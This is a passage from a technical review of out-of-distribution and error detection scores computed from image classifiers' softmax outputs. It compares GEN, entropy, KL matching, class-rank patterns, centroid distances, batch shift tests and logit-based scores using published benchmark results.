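| GEN sum, exponent 0.1 | 3.62 | 4.01 | 3.63 | 3.71 |

MSP, collision entropy and Shannon entropy rank D as more trustworthy than A. GEN and low-order Rényi entropy reverse this order because D gives some probability to every class. If the probabilities are correct, the reversal makes error detection worse, since D's top class is right 84% of the time and A's only 60%. The reversal could still help with OOD detection, because Liang and colleagues found that the logits of the classes not predicted tend to be more nearly equal for unfamiliar images, as they are in D.

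### Cutting off the smallest probabilities

With many classes, the same sensitivity becomes a problem. Suppose a 1,000-class network gives each of its 900 least likely classes a probability of one in a million. Those classes add 226 to the sum. If their probabilities fall to one in ten million, they add only 180. This change moves less than 0.1% of the total probability but lowers the sum by 46. The 100 most likely classes can add at most 63 in total, so noise in the smallest probabilities could easily hide any differences among the largest.

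Liu and colleagues add up the entropy terms for only the M most likely classes, with M set to 100 (10% of the classes) for ImageNet. Including more classes made OOD detection worse for most of their networks. This result fits Hinton and colleagues' warning that the smallest probabilities may be mostly noise.

The truncated score also no longer tracks distance from the uniform vector. With γ = 0.1 and M = 100, a uniform vector over 1,000 classes has a truncated sum of 50, while a vector that divides all its probability equally among 100 classes has a sum of 63. The uniform vector would therefore count as more familiar, even though it represents complete indecision. This may seldom matter in practice, but the derivation justifies only the full sum, and the support for the truncated version comes from experiments.

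### The ImageNet benchmark

The main experiment used six classifiers with publicly released weights. BiT, RepVGG and ResNet-50-D are convolutional networks, while ViT, DeiT and Swin are transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them together. Their accuracy on ImageNet ranged from 80.5% to 85.4%. The familiar inputs were the 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

Four collections supplied the OOD inputs: 17,632 photographs from OpenImage-O, 10,000 plant pictures from iNaturalist, 5,160 images of textures, and the 2,000 deliberately difficult images of ImageNet-O. All four test semantic shift. The OpenImage-O photographs were selected by hand because some older OOD collections contained images indistinguishable from familiar ones.

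The table gives averages over the four collections, in per cent.

| Classifier | AUROC: MSP | AUROC: Shannon | AUROC: GEN | FPR95: MSP | FPR95: Shannon | FPR95: GEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT | 77.0 | 78.6 | 80.0 | 78.7 | 80.9 | 81.0 |
| RepVGG | 78.0 | 79.0 | 81.3 | 70.8 | 71.8 | 66.0 |
| ResNet-50-D | 78.0 | 78.8 | 82.8 | 68.1 | 66.4 | 62.1 |
| DeiT | 79.4 | 80.6 | 84.6 | 66.2 | 61.8 | 59.7 |
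| Swin | 87.6 | 89.6 | 91.5 | 43.4 | 34.4 | 32.3 |
| ViT | 89.3 | 91.9 | 94.3 | 41.9 | 30.4 | 26.1 |

Average AUROC across RepVGG, ResNet-50-D, ViT and DeiT was 81.2% for MSP, 82.6% for Shannon entropy and 85.8% for GEN. Across all six classifiers, the averages were 81.6%, 83.1% and 85.7%. Switching from MSP to Shannon entropy, which uses every probability, gave about a third of GEN's gain over MSP. The rest came from GEN's small exponent and truncation.

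GEN had a higher AUROC than MSP and Shannon entropy with every classifier, which is stronger evidence of its advantage than a single large gain. Its lead over MSP was 7.1 points on ImageNet-O and between 2.8 and 3.6 points on the other datasets. But a higher AUROC did not always mean a lower FPR95. On ImageNet-O, GEN's AUROC was 4.7 points above Shannon entropy's, but both had an FPR95 of about 78%.

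The same problem is clearer with BiT. On all four collections, GEN had a higher AUROC than MSP but also a higher, and therefore worse, FPR95. On ImageNet-O it accepted 97.3% of the unfamiliar images, more than the 95% that a detector assigning random scores would accept. A likely reason is that some familiar images have widely spread probabilities, which lower the threshold, as in the toy example with twenty familiar inputs.

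In Liu and colleagues' results, the energy score, which is computed from the logits, outperformed GEN on ViT, with an AUROC of 94.9% compared with 94.3% and an FPR95 of 22.5% compared with 26.1%. This is an exception to their statement that GEN had the best AUROC on every architecture among methods that need no training data. ViT was also the only architecture in the truncation tests on which including more classes did not reduce performance. The smallest probabilities may therefore be less noisy in some networks than in others.

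GEN averaged an AUROC of 85.7% over the six classifiers without using stored data, slightly above the 85.1% for KL matching, which compares each vector with a stored average for each class.

### How much depends on tuning

Liu and colleagues chose γ = 0.1 and M = 100 based on results from the same OOD collections used in the main comparison. They acknowledge that this is unsuitable for real applications, where the user doesn't know what unfamiliar inputs will look like. As a check, they kept the settings fixed and tested the score on two collections of scene photographs, SUN and Places, after removing classes that overlap with ImageNet.

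The supplement to *GEN* reports an average AUROC of 83.9% for GEN and 83.1% for MSP on these collections, with FPR95 at 63.7% for GEN and 66.9% for MSP. GEN's AUROC advantage is 0.8 points, down from 4.2 on the original collections. Tuning may explain part of the drop, but scene photographs could also be a less favourable test. The comparison omits Shannon entropy, which beat MSP by 1.5 points on the original collections, so it does not show whether GEN's exponent and truncation improve on ordinary entropy when they are chosen without using the OOD data.

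Temperature can also change the comparison. Liu and colleagues state in the main paper that rescaling the logits should not affect MSP's AUROC, but their supplement shows that it does. With Swin, MSP's AUROC was 78.0% at a temperature of 0.2, 87.6% at the usual value of 1 and 88.5% at 2. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 also lowered FPR95 from 43.4% to 37.3%. This adjustment therefore gives MSP part of GEN's advantage without a new score. GEN's AUROC was less sensitive to temperature.

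### A comparison across networks and training methods

The six ImageNet classifiers differed in architecture, training and accuracy, so it is hard to tell why a score worked better on one than another. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, varied these factors more systematically. They tested 22 scores on 280 VGG-13 convolutional networks and 40 vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet. The networks classified CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100 grouped into 20 broader classes, or TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Some training methods used ordinary cross-entropy, while others also trained the network to estimate its confidence or to abstain.

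The scores included GEN, the Shannon, Rényi and collision entropies, and guessing entropy. Guessing entropy is the expected number of guesses to find the right class when guessing from the most probable class to the least. It is 1.46 for A and 2.00 for B.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier sorted the OOD collections into near, middle and far groups by their distance from the training images, measured with CLIP, a separate model that represents images and text in a common space. For CIFAR-10, the near group contained other small photographs of objects, and the far group contained large scenes and textures. In each setting, they identified groups of top scores whose differences were not statistically significant.

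With VGG-13, energy and the maximum logit most consistently led on near-OOD images. Scores based on the network's internal features became more competitive as the images grew less like the training data. With the transformers, these feature-based scores led in most settings. Entropy scores did not regularly lead at OOD detection, though guessing entropy was among the leaders for transformers trained on TinyImageNet and tested on far-OOD images. GEN's best results were in detecting the classifier's own mistakes, where it and MSP were among the leading scores.

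These results are much less favourable to GEN than the original benchmark, but the two studies differ in several ways:

- The networks had between 10 and 200 classes instead of 1,000, which leaves less room for the other probabilities to matter.
- Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tuned the scores on familiar images only, according to how well they caught errors. This is a fairer test of what a user could do in practice, but as D showed, a good setting for errors may be a poor one for unfamiliar inputs.
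- They compared OOD images only with familiar images that the classifier had labelled correctly. Liu and colleagues used the whole ImageNet validation set, including the 15–20% that their classifiers got wrong.

A score's absence from a leading group is also weak evidence that it performs worse. When Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier corrected for the large number of comparisons, every group kept its original members, but the average group size grew from 2.8 scores to 5.0. Some scores that were initially left out were therefore not distinguishable from the leading ones.

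### Shannon and Rényi entropy on ImageNet

Another experiment in the same study more closely resembles the original GEN benchmark. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested 47 pretrained ImageNet classifiers on eight OOD collections and asked which single score came closest, on average, to matching the best score in each case.

Plain Shannon entropy ranked first on the two collections most like ImageNet, ahead of GEN and the feature-based scores. However, Rényi entropy was the best single choice on those collections for 16 ResNet-50 classifiers trained in different ways, and for a mixed group of 11 other architectures. Feature-based scores did better for three families of newer networks (vision transformers, Swin and ConvNeXt). They also did better on the six collections less like ImageNet when the researchers pooled all 47 classifiers.

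These results support using the whole vector more than they support GEN in particular. Entropy scores can be the best single choice with 1,000 classes and closely related OOD images, a setting where Liu and colleagues' results also suggest a benefit. But GEN beat Shannon entropy with all six classifiers in the earlier benchmark, while Shannon entropy did better on the near collections here. The best score was also identified in hindsight from the same results, so they do not show that a user could have picked the right entropy in advance.

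Changing only how a classifier is trained can change how detectors rank. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe an earlier study in which Krumpl and colleagues compared 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 classifiers that differed only in their training recipes. No detector was best for every recipe. Average AUROC generally rose with classifier accuracy but fell slightly for some recipes that improved accuracy through strong regularisation, such as blending pairs of training images.

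Some of this variation is related to the geometry of the last layer. In the main experiment, networks with similar degrees of neural collapse tended to have similar rankings of scores, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.70 depending on the network and training method. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used this pattern to recommend a shortlist of scores for a new network without using any OOD data. The method worked well between two families of convolutional networks, but on the 47 ImageNet classifiers, a random shortlist of the same size did almost as well. Users therefore can't yet rely on measurements of the last layer to choose between entropy, GEN and other scores.

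### Small training sets

The amount of training data can matter more than the choice of score. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) trained a small network on 500, 1,000 or 5,000 MNIST handwritten digits and used Shannon entropy to detect four kinds of unfamiliar image. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

| Training images | Clothing | Characters from 50 alphabets | Japanese characters | Letters in various fonts |
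|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 52.4 | 14.5 | 66.2 | 54.2 |
| 1,000 | 68.0 | 85.8 | 73.0 | 66.2 |
| 5,000 | 79.3 | 71.7 | 84.0 | 82.5 |

An AUROC of 14.5% is far worse than guessing, since it means the network gave the unfamiliar character a lower entropy than the digit in about 85% of pairs. On the same test, the AUROC was 85.8% with 1,000 training images and 71.7% with 5,000, so more data did not steadily improve it. Reversing the score would have helped in the worst case, but a user would have needed examples of the unfamiliar characters beforehand to know that.

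Raina and Schmah also trained a Bayesian network, which represents uncertainty about its own weights, and averaged the vectors from 500 sampled versions of it. With 500 training images, the entropy of the average vector detected the same characters with an AUROC of 99.1%, so the entropy formula did not cause the worst result. The Bayesian network also classified digits more accurately (92.6% compared with 84.2%), so averaging may not account for the whole improvement.

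Pretraining helped a single network too. A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images had entropy AUROCs between 82.7% and 95.9%, depending on the OOD collection. Averaging the vectors of a Bayesian version improved these scores by only 0.3 to 1.1 points. Pearce and colleagues also found strong results for pretrained networks.

### Anomalies other than new classes

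Nearly all these benchmarks use images from classes or collections that the classifier has not seen. Real data can become unfamiliar in other ways. *Beyond a Single Signal* (Ray, 2026) constructs examples of these, including an unobserved common cause, a new variable that affects the outcome, and a change in how an existing variable affects it.

One example uses census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. To simulate a change in the relationship between education and income, Ray flips the correct answer at random for half of the people with middling levels of education. The inputs stay the same, so a fixed classifier produces the same softmax vectors as before. No entropy score computed from those vectors can detect the change, even if the score performs well on ImageNet.

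In Ray's image examples, inverting a photograph's brightness, blurring it or adding a red tint changes its appearance but not its correct label. High entropy might usefully warn that the classifier's prediction is unreliable, but rejecting every altered image would also discard correct predictions. A benchmark of new classes cannot show how a score should treat these images, because every prediction on a new class is wrong.

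Even among new classes, an image's similarity to the training images does not reliably predict how hard it is to detect. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier point out that a classifier that relies on texture or background may be confident about images that CLIP places far from the training data. CLIP may also place a scratched machine part very close to an undamaged one, since both show the same object. A high AUROC on a "far" collection therefore does not guarantee that the score will detect other inputs that are just as different by human judgment or CLIP distance.

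## Benchmark tests against stored reference predictions

MSP, entropy and GEN use only the current input's softmax vector and ignore which class each probability belongs to. They therefore give the same score to a vector split between "wolf" and "husky", which is common for photographs of wolves, and one with the same probabilities split between "wolf" and "teapot", which is rare. A detector can distinguish the two by comparing them with a record of the vectors that the classifier produced on familiar inputs.

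### KL matching

With hundreds of classes, a familiar image may have a low MSP only because several similar classes share the probability. Some classes therefore tend to receive less confident predictions than others. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, developed KL matching to allow for this. It works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on held-out familiar images and group them by predicted class. This step does not need the correct labels.
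2. Average the softmax vectors in each group. The average for class k is its template, dₖ.
3. For a new input with vector p, compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence from each template, KL(p ‖ dₖ) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / dₖᵢ).
4. Use the smallest of these divergences as the anomaly score.

Suppose a five-class network often confuses class 1 with class 2, so its template for class 1 is (0.80, 0.14, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02), and the other templates are further away. Vector A, (0.60, 0.37, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), has a divergence of 0.17 from this template, and vector B, (0.60, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10), has a divergence of 0.28. Swapping A's probabilities for classes 2 and 3 raises its divergence to 0.87, but leaves MSP and every entropy score unchanged.

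A drawback of the formula is that a vector giving class 1 all the probability has a divergence of −ln 0.80 = 0.22, so KL matching ranks it as less familiar than A. A template averages confident and uncertain predictions, so it may resemble few individual predictions.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. KL matching raised AUROC from 80% for MSP to 99% on computer-generated blobs, but the gains on real photographs were smaller. AUROC rose from 80% to 85% on textures and from 75% to 79% on one collection of scenes, and stayed at 79% on another. With a network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, AUROC rose from 65% to 79% on textures and from 61% to 65% on other kinds of scene. Using the largest logit as the score worked about as well without any stored data, so Hendrycks and colleagues recommended it instead.

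### Class-rank patterns

*ExCeL* (Karunanayake, Seneviratne and Chawla, 2023) stores the order of the classes instead of their probabilities. It reports that when a CIFAR-100 network correctly recognises an elephant, "bear" comes second, third and fourth about 8% of the time each, compared with 1% each if the other 99 classes were in random order. Unfamiliar images that the network labels "elephant" need not show this pattern.

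For each class, ExCeL builds a table of how often every other class appears at each rank among correctly classified training images. It then replaces these frequencies with rewards and penalties. With 100 classes, a class gets 10/99 at a rank where it appears at least five times as often as chance, 1/99 where it appears more often than chance but less than five times as often, −1/99 where it appears less often than chance, and −10/99 where it never appears. To compute a new image's rank score, ExCeL uses the table for the image's predicted class and adds up the values across the image's whole ranking.

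ExCeL's final score is 0.8 times the rank score plus 0.2 times the largest logit. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so a user could compute the rank score from the softmax vector but would need the largest logit separately. ExCeL also needs far more storage than KL matching because it keeps a full table for every class, for a total of a million entries with 100 classes and a billion with 1,000.

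Karunanayake and colleagues compared 22 scores on near- and far-OOD images, using ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet-200, a 200-class version of ImageNet. Each cell gives AUROC and then FPR95, in per cent.

| Score | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.3 / 54.8 | 77.8 / 58.7 | 83.3 / 54.8 | 90.1 / 35.4 |
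| KL matching | 76.6 / 77.9 | 76.2 / 71.7 | 80.8 / 70.3 | 88.5 / 40.9 |
| GEN | 81.3 / 54.4 | 79.7 / 56.7 | 83.7 / 55.2 | 91.4 / 32.1 |
| Largest logit | 81.1 / 55.5 | 79.7 / 56.7 | 82.9 / 59.8 | 91.1 / 34.0 |
| ExCeL | 80.7 / 55.2 | 82.0 / 52.2 | 82.4 / 57.9 | 92.0 / 28.5 |

ExCeL combines the rank pattern with the largest logit, so the fairest measure of what the pattern adds is the difference between ExCeL and the largest logit alone. On far-OOD images, adding the pattern raised AUROC on both datasets and lowered FPR95 by 4 to 6 points. On near-OOD images, it slightly lowered both AUROC and FPR95. An unfamiliar animal may well produce the same runner-up classes as a familiar one, which would explain why the pattern helps less there.

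The benefit also varied among the far-OOD collections. On CIFAR-100, ExCeL clearly outperformed the largest-logit score for house numbers and textures but not for scenes from Places365. Karunanayake and colleagues attribute this to nearly random class rankings for the scenes. That does not fully explain the result, because random rankings should still receive fewer rewards, on average, than the rankings for familiar images.

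KL matching did worse than MSP in every column. The gap was largest on near-OOD images for CIFAR-100, where KL matching accepted 77.9% and MSP accepted 54.8%. This contrasts with the ImageNet results of Hendrycks and colleagues, and with the GEN benchmark, where KL matching beat MSP by an average of 3.5 points of AUROC. Both of those tests used 1,000 classes. Templates may be more useful when many classes have close relatives, but the studies also used different networks and OOD images.

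### Distance to class centroids

A centroid is the average of a group of points, so KL matching's templates are centroids too. Sikar, Garcez and colleagues (2024), in *When to Accept Automated Predictions and When to Defer to Human Judgment?*, use the ordinary straight-line distance to a centroid as a measure of confidence, and Sikar and colleagues extended the tests to unfamiliar images in 2025. The procedure has four steps:

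1. For each class, average the softmax vectors of the training images that the network classifies correctly.
2. Refine these averages with K-means, a clustering algorithm that repeatedly assigns each vector to the nearest centroid and moves each centroid to the mean of its vectors.
3. Set each class's threshold to the smallest distance between an incorrect prediction and the class's centroid.
4. For a new input, measure the distance from its vector to the centroid of the predicted class. If the distance is at or above the threshold, answer "unknown" and pass the input to a person.

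The refinement changes little. On MNIST, K-means assigned all but two of about 59,000 correctly classified digits to the centroid of their own class. One exception was a 6 that lay very slightly closer to the centroid for 5. The network gave it probabilities of 0.495 for "6" and 0.491 for "5".

The centroids are also nearly one-hot, meaning that almost all the probability is on one class. Two different one-hot vectors are √2 = 1.414 apart, and the MNIST centroids were between 1.368 and 1.402 apart. If the centroid for the predicted class k is exactly one-hot, the squared distance to it is

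d² = (1 − pₖ)² + Σ_{i≠k} pᵢ² = 1 − 2pₖ + Σᵢ pᵢ²

For A, this gives a squared distance of 1 − 1.20 + 0.497 = 0.297, or a distance of 0.55. For B, it gives 1 − 1.20 + 0.400 = 0.200, or a distance of 0.45. The centroid distance therefore ranks B as safer than A, the reverse of the entropy ranking. When two vectors have the same MSP, concentrating the remaining probability on one rival increases the sum of squares and moves the vector further from the centroid.

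This is probably the wrong order for OOD detection, because Liang and colleagues found that vectors shaped like B were more typical of unfamiliar images. This order would suit error detection in an underconfident network, but overconfidence is more common.

The effect is small in any case. If m is the MSP, the sum of squares of the other probabilities is largest when one class has all of the remaining 1 − m, and smallest when the classes share it equally. With K classes, the distance must therefore satisfy

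(1 − m) √(K / (K − 1)) ≤ d ≤ (1 − m) √2

For ten classes, the distance is always between 1.05 and 1.41 times 1 − MSP. A threshold of 0.05 therefore accepts every vector with an MSP above 0.965 and rejects every vector with an MSP below 0.953, so the other probabilities can change the decision only between those values. These limits are approximate because real centroids lie slightly away from the one-hot vectors, which matters at such a short distance.

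### The threshold rule and its results

According to the 2024 study, predictions with distances below its threshold should be 100% accurate. On the MNIST training set, the smallest distances ranged from 0.685 to 0.725 across the ten digits. But the study's counts show that these are distances to the centroid of the *true* class. For example, the 33 errors listed under 0 are zeros that the network mistook for other digits.

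These values follow largely from geometry. If the true class has probability t and the network predicts another class, that other class must have a probability of at least t. The squared distance to the true class's one-hot vector is then at least (1 − t)² + t², which is never less than 1/2, so every such error is at least 0.707 from that vector, whatever the network. In use, however, only the predicted class is available, and a confident error lies very close to that class's centroid, so a threshold near 0.7 would accept it.

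The 2025 study measured distances to the centroid of the predicted class and tried a range of thresholds. The table gives the percentage of images that the MNIST network rejected. The letters and photographs belong to none of the network's classes. The other handwritten digits have valid labels but come from a different collection.

| Distance threshold | MNIST digits | Other handwritten digits | Handwritten letters | CIFAR-10 photographs |
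|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 14.5 |
| 0.2 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 42.0 | 83.5 |
| 0.1 | 6.1 | 27.6 | 53.0 | 93.1 |
| 0.05 | 8.2 | 32.2 | 61.3 | 97.0 |

The strictest threshold rejected nearly all the photographs but accepted more than a third of the letters. One lower-case z was 0.009 from the centroid for 2. A threshold that accepts 95% of the MNIST digits would lie between 0.1 and 0.2, so FPR95 is between 47% and 58% for letters and between 7% and 17% for photographs. The MNIST digits were training images, so the results would probably be worse with new digits.

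Predictions closer to a centroid were more often correct. Among the MNIST training images with a distance below 0.8, there were 64 correct predictions for every wrong one, and below 0.05 there were 632. Still, about 87 of the 55,056 digits within 0.05 of a centroid were misclassified. Excluding every known error would require a threshold below 0.05 for at least one class, which would reject even more correct predictions.

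Neither study compares centroid distance with MSP. The rejection rates show that the softmax vector contains a useful signal, but not that centroid distance adds anything to MSP. A direct test would be to set an MSP threshold that also rejects 8.2% of the MNIST digits, then count how many letters, photographs and errors it rejects. The inequality above suggests that the results would be similar.

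Whether a centroid adds information also depends on the distance measure. *Igeood* (2022) uses the Fisher–Rao distance between probability distributions, which for two softmax vectors p and q equals 2 arccos(Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ)). If the centroids are one-hot, the distance to the nearest one is 2 arccos(√MSP), which ranks inputs as MSP does. *Igeood* also proposes summing the distances to all the class centroids, so that every class contributes to the score. With one-hot centroids, this sum is 12.0 for A and 11.4 for B. A fully confident vector scores 12.6 and a uniform one 11.1, so A appears more trustworthy than B, as it does under entropy.

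Centroids can also show which classes a network is likely to confuse. In *The Misclassification Likelihood Matrix*, Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2024) find the shortest distance from any image of one digit to the centroid of another. They take the reciprocals of these distances and rescale them so that the values for each true digit sum to one. Their data are 1.21 million images, made by altering the MNIST test set with blur, noise, fog and other effects. Despite its name, the matrix measures closeness to the wrong centroid rather than frequency of error. Each value depends on the single closest image, so one badly written digit could change it a great deal.

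### Adjusting scores for each class

Stored predictions can be used more simply to judge each score against what is normal for its class. Matuszewski and Sintorn (2022), in *Interpreting deep learning output for out-of-distribution detection*, trained a network to recognise 14 kinds of virus in electron-microscope images. A class's average logit on images of that class ranged from 37.6 for Ebola to 77.7 for papilloma. A logit of 50 is 1.4 standard deviations above average for Ebola but 1.6 below for papilloma.

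For each class, Matuszewski and Sintorn fit a statistical model that compares a new logit with the stored logits of images that did and did not belong to that class. Unlike softmax probabilities, the resulting values do not have to sum to one, so they can all be low, which suggests an unknown virus, or several can be high, which suggests that the image resembles more than one known virus. The OOD images show eight other viruses photographed with the same instruments. This is more realistic than many benchmarks, where the unfamiliar images come from an unrelated collection.

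Classes can also differ because some are much rarer than others in the training data. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution* (2024) corrects for this with the frequency of each class and a scaling factor that depends on both the class and the input. Learning the scaling factor requires a separate training step, so a stored table of class frequencies is not enough for the correction.

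### Detecting a change in a batch

A large group of softmax vectors can show a clear change even when each vector is ambiguous on its own. Suppose a network usually gives "cat" a probability below 0.01 on 70% of images, but on only 40% of this week's images. The mix of inputs has probably changed, even if no single image is unusual.

Black-box shift detection compares a classifier's outputs on old and new data to find such changes. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) tested a version that uses the whole softmax vector. For each class, this version applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the old and new probabilities. In the example above, the gap is at least 0.30, because the shares of images with a probability below 0.01 are 0.70 and 0.40.

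A ten-class network requires ten such tests. If each had a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% by the number of tests, so the method reports a change only if some class has a p-value below 0.005. For a batch of 100 images and a large reference set, the correction raises the gap needed to report a change from about 0.14 to 0.17. With 1,000 classes the gap would be about 0.23, so the correction does not make the method unusable for large classifiers.

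Rabanser and colleagues applied many kinds of change to MNIST and CIFAR-10, including noise, rotation, missing classes and adversarial examples. They compared the test on whole vectors with a chi-squared test that used only the predicted labels. The table gives the percentage of changes detected.

| Images in the batch | Whole vectors | Predicted labels only |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 | 3 |
| 50 | 47 | 12 |
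| 100 | 47 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 70 | 46 |
| 10,000 | 79 | 57 |

Whole vectors did better than predicted labels at every batch size, and 50 vectors detected about as many changes as 1,000 labels. They also beat the other inputs tried in the same kind of test, including raw pixels. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) calls the method's results on these datasets state of the art.

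The experiment does not show how much the non-maximal probabilities contributed, because a predicted label omits the MSP as well as the other entries. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on MSP alone might have recovered much of the difference, but it would miss changes in the class probabilities that left the MSP distribution the same. This would happen if a network predicted different classes with the same confidence as before.

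Testing the classes separately worked better than testing the vectors as a whole. A kernel test on the joint distribution of all ten probabilities detected 35% of the changes with 100 images and 50% with 1,000. The separate tests detected 47% and 70%. A joint test can in principle detect changes in how the probabilities vary together, but here that advantage did not make up for its lower sensitivity.

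Detection depended heavily on the kind of change. With 10,000 images, the separate tests always detected large rotations and shifts of position, but detected faint noise only 10% of the time. They detected the removal of images from one class 70% of the time with 10,000 images and 7% with 100. When a change affected only a tenth of the images in a batch of 100, they detected it 25% of the time, compared with 64% when it affected every image. Rabanser and colleagues suggest examining inputs individually when few of them are unusual.

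A batch of adversarial examples can also change the distribution. The tests detected 43% of the adversarial changes with 100 images and 90% with 10,000. The attack was an early one that ignores the detector, and Rabanser and colleagues say their approach is not a defence against worst-case attacks. Many different inputs produce the same vector, so an attacker could in principle change the images without changing the distribution of outputs.

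A detected change does not always mean that the classifier has become less accurate. The researchers trained a network on photographs of objects turned by up to 175 degrees and tested it on the same objects turned further. The tests detected the difference, but accuracy did not fall. The tests even detected a difference between MNIST's training and test sets, apparently because the handwritten 6s slant differently.

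### Estimating accuracy without labels

A user who detects a change will usually want to know whether accuracy has fallen. The average MSP over a batch gives an estimate, but it fails when a network confidently assigns most images to a few classes. *Confidence and Dispersity Speak* (2023) stacks a batch's softmax vectors into a matrix, one row per image, and computes its nuclear norm. This is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how far the rows extend in different directions. Dividing the norm by √(min(n, K) × n), for n images and K classes, gives a score of at most 1.

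Four images and two classes are enough to show how it works:

| Predictions for the four images | Average MSP | Normalised nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|
| Two certain of class 1, two certain of class 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All four certain of class 1 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Two (0.8, 0.2), two (0.2, 0.8) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| All four (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The two measures differ only in the second row, where the network confidently predicts the same class for every input. The nuclear norm is high only when the predictions are confident and together cover many classes.

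Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, tested 12 such measures on many altered versions of each test set, such as blurred or low-contrast copies. For each network, they fitted a straight line relating a measure to the true accuracy. The table gives the average R², the share of the variation in accuracy that the line explains. The column for predicted labels uses a measure of how unevenly those labels are spread over the classes.

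| Test images | Average MSP | Average entropy | Predicted labels only | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.891 | 0.888 | 0.965 | 0.992 |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 0.772 | 0.769 | 0.970 | 0.989 |
| ImageNet, flat distortions | 0.876 | 0.831 | 0.931 | 0.981 |
| ImageNet, distortions using scene depth | 0.956 | 0.916 | 0.875 | 0.975 |

The nuclear norm was more accurate than the other three measures in every row and more consistent across networks. For a ConvNeXt network on the flat ImageNet distortions, R² was 0.967 for the nuclear norm, compared with 0.543 for average MSP and 0.355 for average entropy.

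Average entropy uses all the probabilities in each vector, yet it never beat average MSP. The measure based only on predicted labels beat both in three of the four rows. Most of the nuclear norm's advantage therefore seems to come from comparing predictions across images rather than from how each vector divides the probability outside its top class. A useful further test would replace each vector's non-maximal probabilities with equal values and recompute the nuclear norm.

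The nuclear norm also depends on the true classes being reasonably balanced. In a clinic where nearly every patient is healthy, a good classifier should give the same answer most of the time, but this would lower the nuclear norm and wrongly suggest that the classifier is failing. Deng and colleagues tested this by making some ImageNet classes rarer than others. The nuclear norm became less reliable when the rarest class had fewer than 40% as many images as the most common one, while average MSP continued to track accuracy well.

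Comparing different networks on the same unlabelled images is harder, because networks can differ in how confident they usually are. For ImageNet networks, the nuclear norm's ranking had an average correlation of 0.935 with the true ranking, compared with 0.809 for average MSP. A method that counts the images whose MSP exceeds a threshold chosen on labelled data did slightly better, at 0.942. For CIFAR-10 networks, the correlation was 0.858 for the nuclear norm and 0.907 for the measure based on predicted labels alone.

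## Comparisons of softmax probabilities with logits and features

A classifier loses some information when it computes softmax probabilities from its internal features. The last layer discards some of the variation in the features when it converts them into logits. Softmax then removes the overall level of the logits. Scores computed from logits or features can use this lost information, so comparing them with scores computed from probabilities tests how much the loss matters.

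### The number that softmax removes

Logits of (5, 2, 0) and (15, 12, 10) both give the vector (0.946, 0.047, 0.006). Taking logarithms of the softmax formula shows what has gone:

ln pᵢ = zᵢ − L, where L = ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

L is 5.05 for the smaller logits and 15.05 for the larger ones. Every logit can be reconstructed from L and the exact probabilities. Softmax therefore removes a single number and preserves all the differences between logits.

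Training does little to control that number. *Sample-free white-box out-of-distribution detection for deep learning* (Begon and Geurts, 2021) gives the rate at which cross-entropy changes with each logit as pⱼ − yⱼ, where yⱼ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. These rates sum to zero, so adding the same amount to every logit does not change the loss. The level of the logits depends on the network's design, any penalty for large weights, and the features the network learns for telling classes apart. It may be higher for familiar inputs, but the loss does not require this.

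The same formula applies to the non-maximal probabilities. The wrong class with the highest probability has the largest rate, so training pushes it down the most. Begon and Geurts conclude that training tends to even out the probabilities of the wrong classes.

### Saturation

When one logit is far above the rest, MSP is so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to exactly 1. This takes a lead over the next-largest logit of about 17 in 32-bit arithmetic, about 8 in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 10 if a service reports four decimal places. Logits of (20, 0, 0) and (30, 0, 0) both give an MSP of 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, so no MSP threshold can separate them. *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (2019) describes this as a lack of sensitivity to growth in the largest logit, which some adversarial attacks exploit.

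The non-maximal probabilities can still distinguish such inputs, because computers store very small numbers with high relative precision. In this example, each of these probabilities is 2 × 10⁻⁹ with the smaller logits and 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ with the larger ones, so a score based on their logarithms can tell the inputs apart. Rounding the output to a few decimal places removes this advantage, because the small probabilities all become zero.

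### MaxLogit and the energy score

Hendrycks and colleagues proposed the largest logit, which they called MaxLogit, as a score for detecting OOD inputs. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) introduced the energy score for the same purpose. The paper defines energy as −L and reverses its sign so that familiar inputs score higher. The energy score is therefore L, the number that softmax removes, and MaxLogit is L plus the logarithm of MSP.

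| Logits | MSP | MaxLogit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 2, 0) | 0.946 | 5 | 5.05 |
| (15, 12, 10) | 0.946 | 15 | 15.05 |
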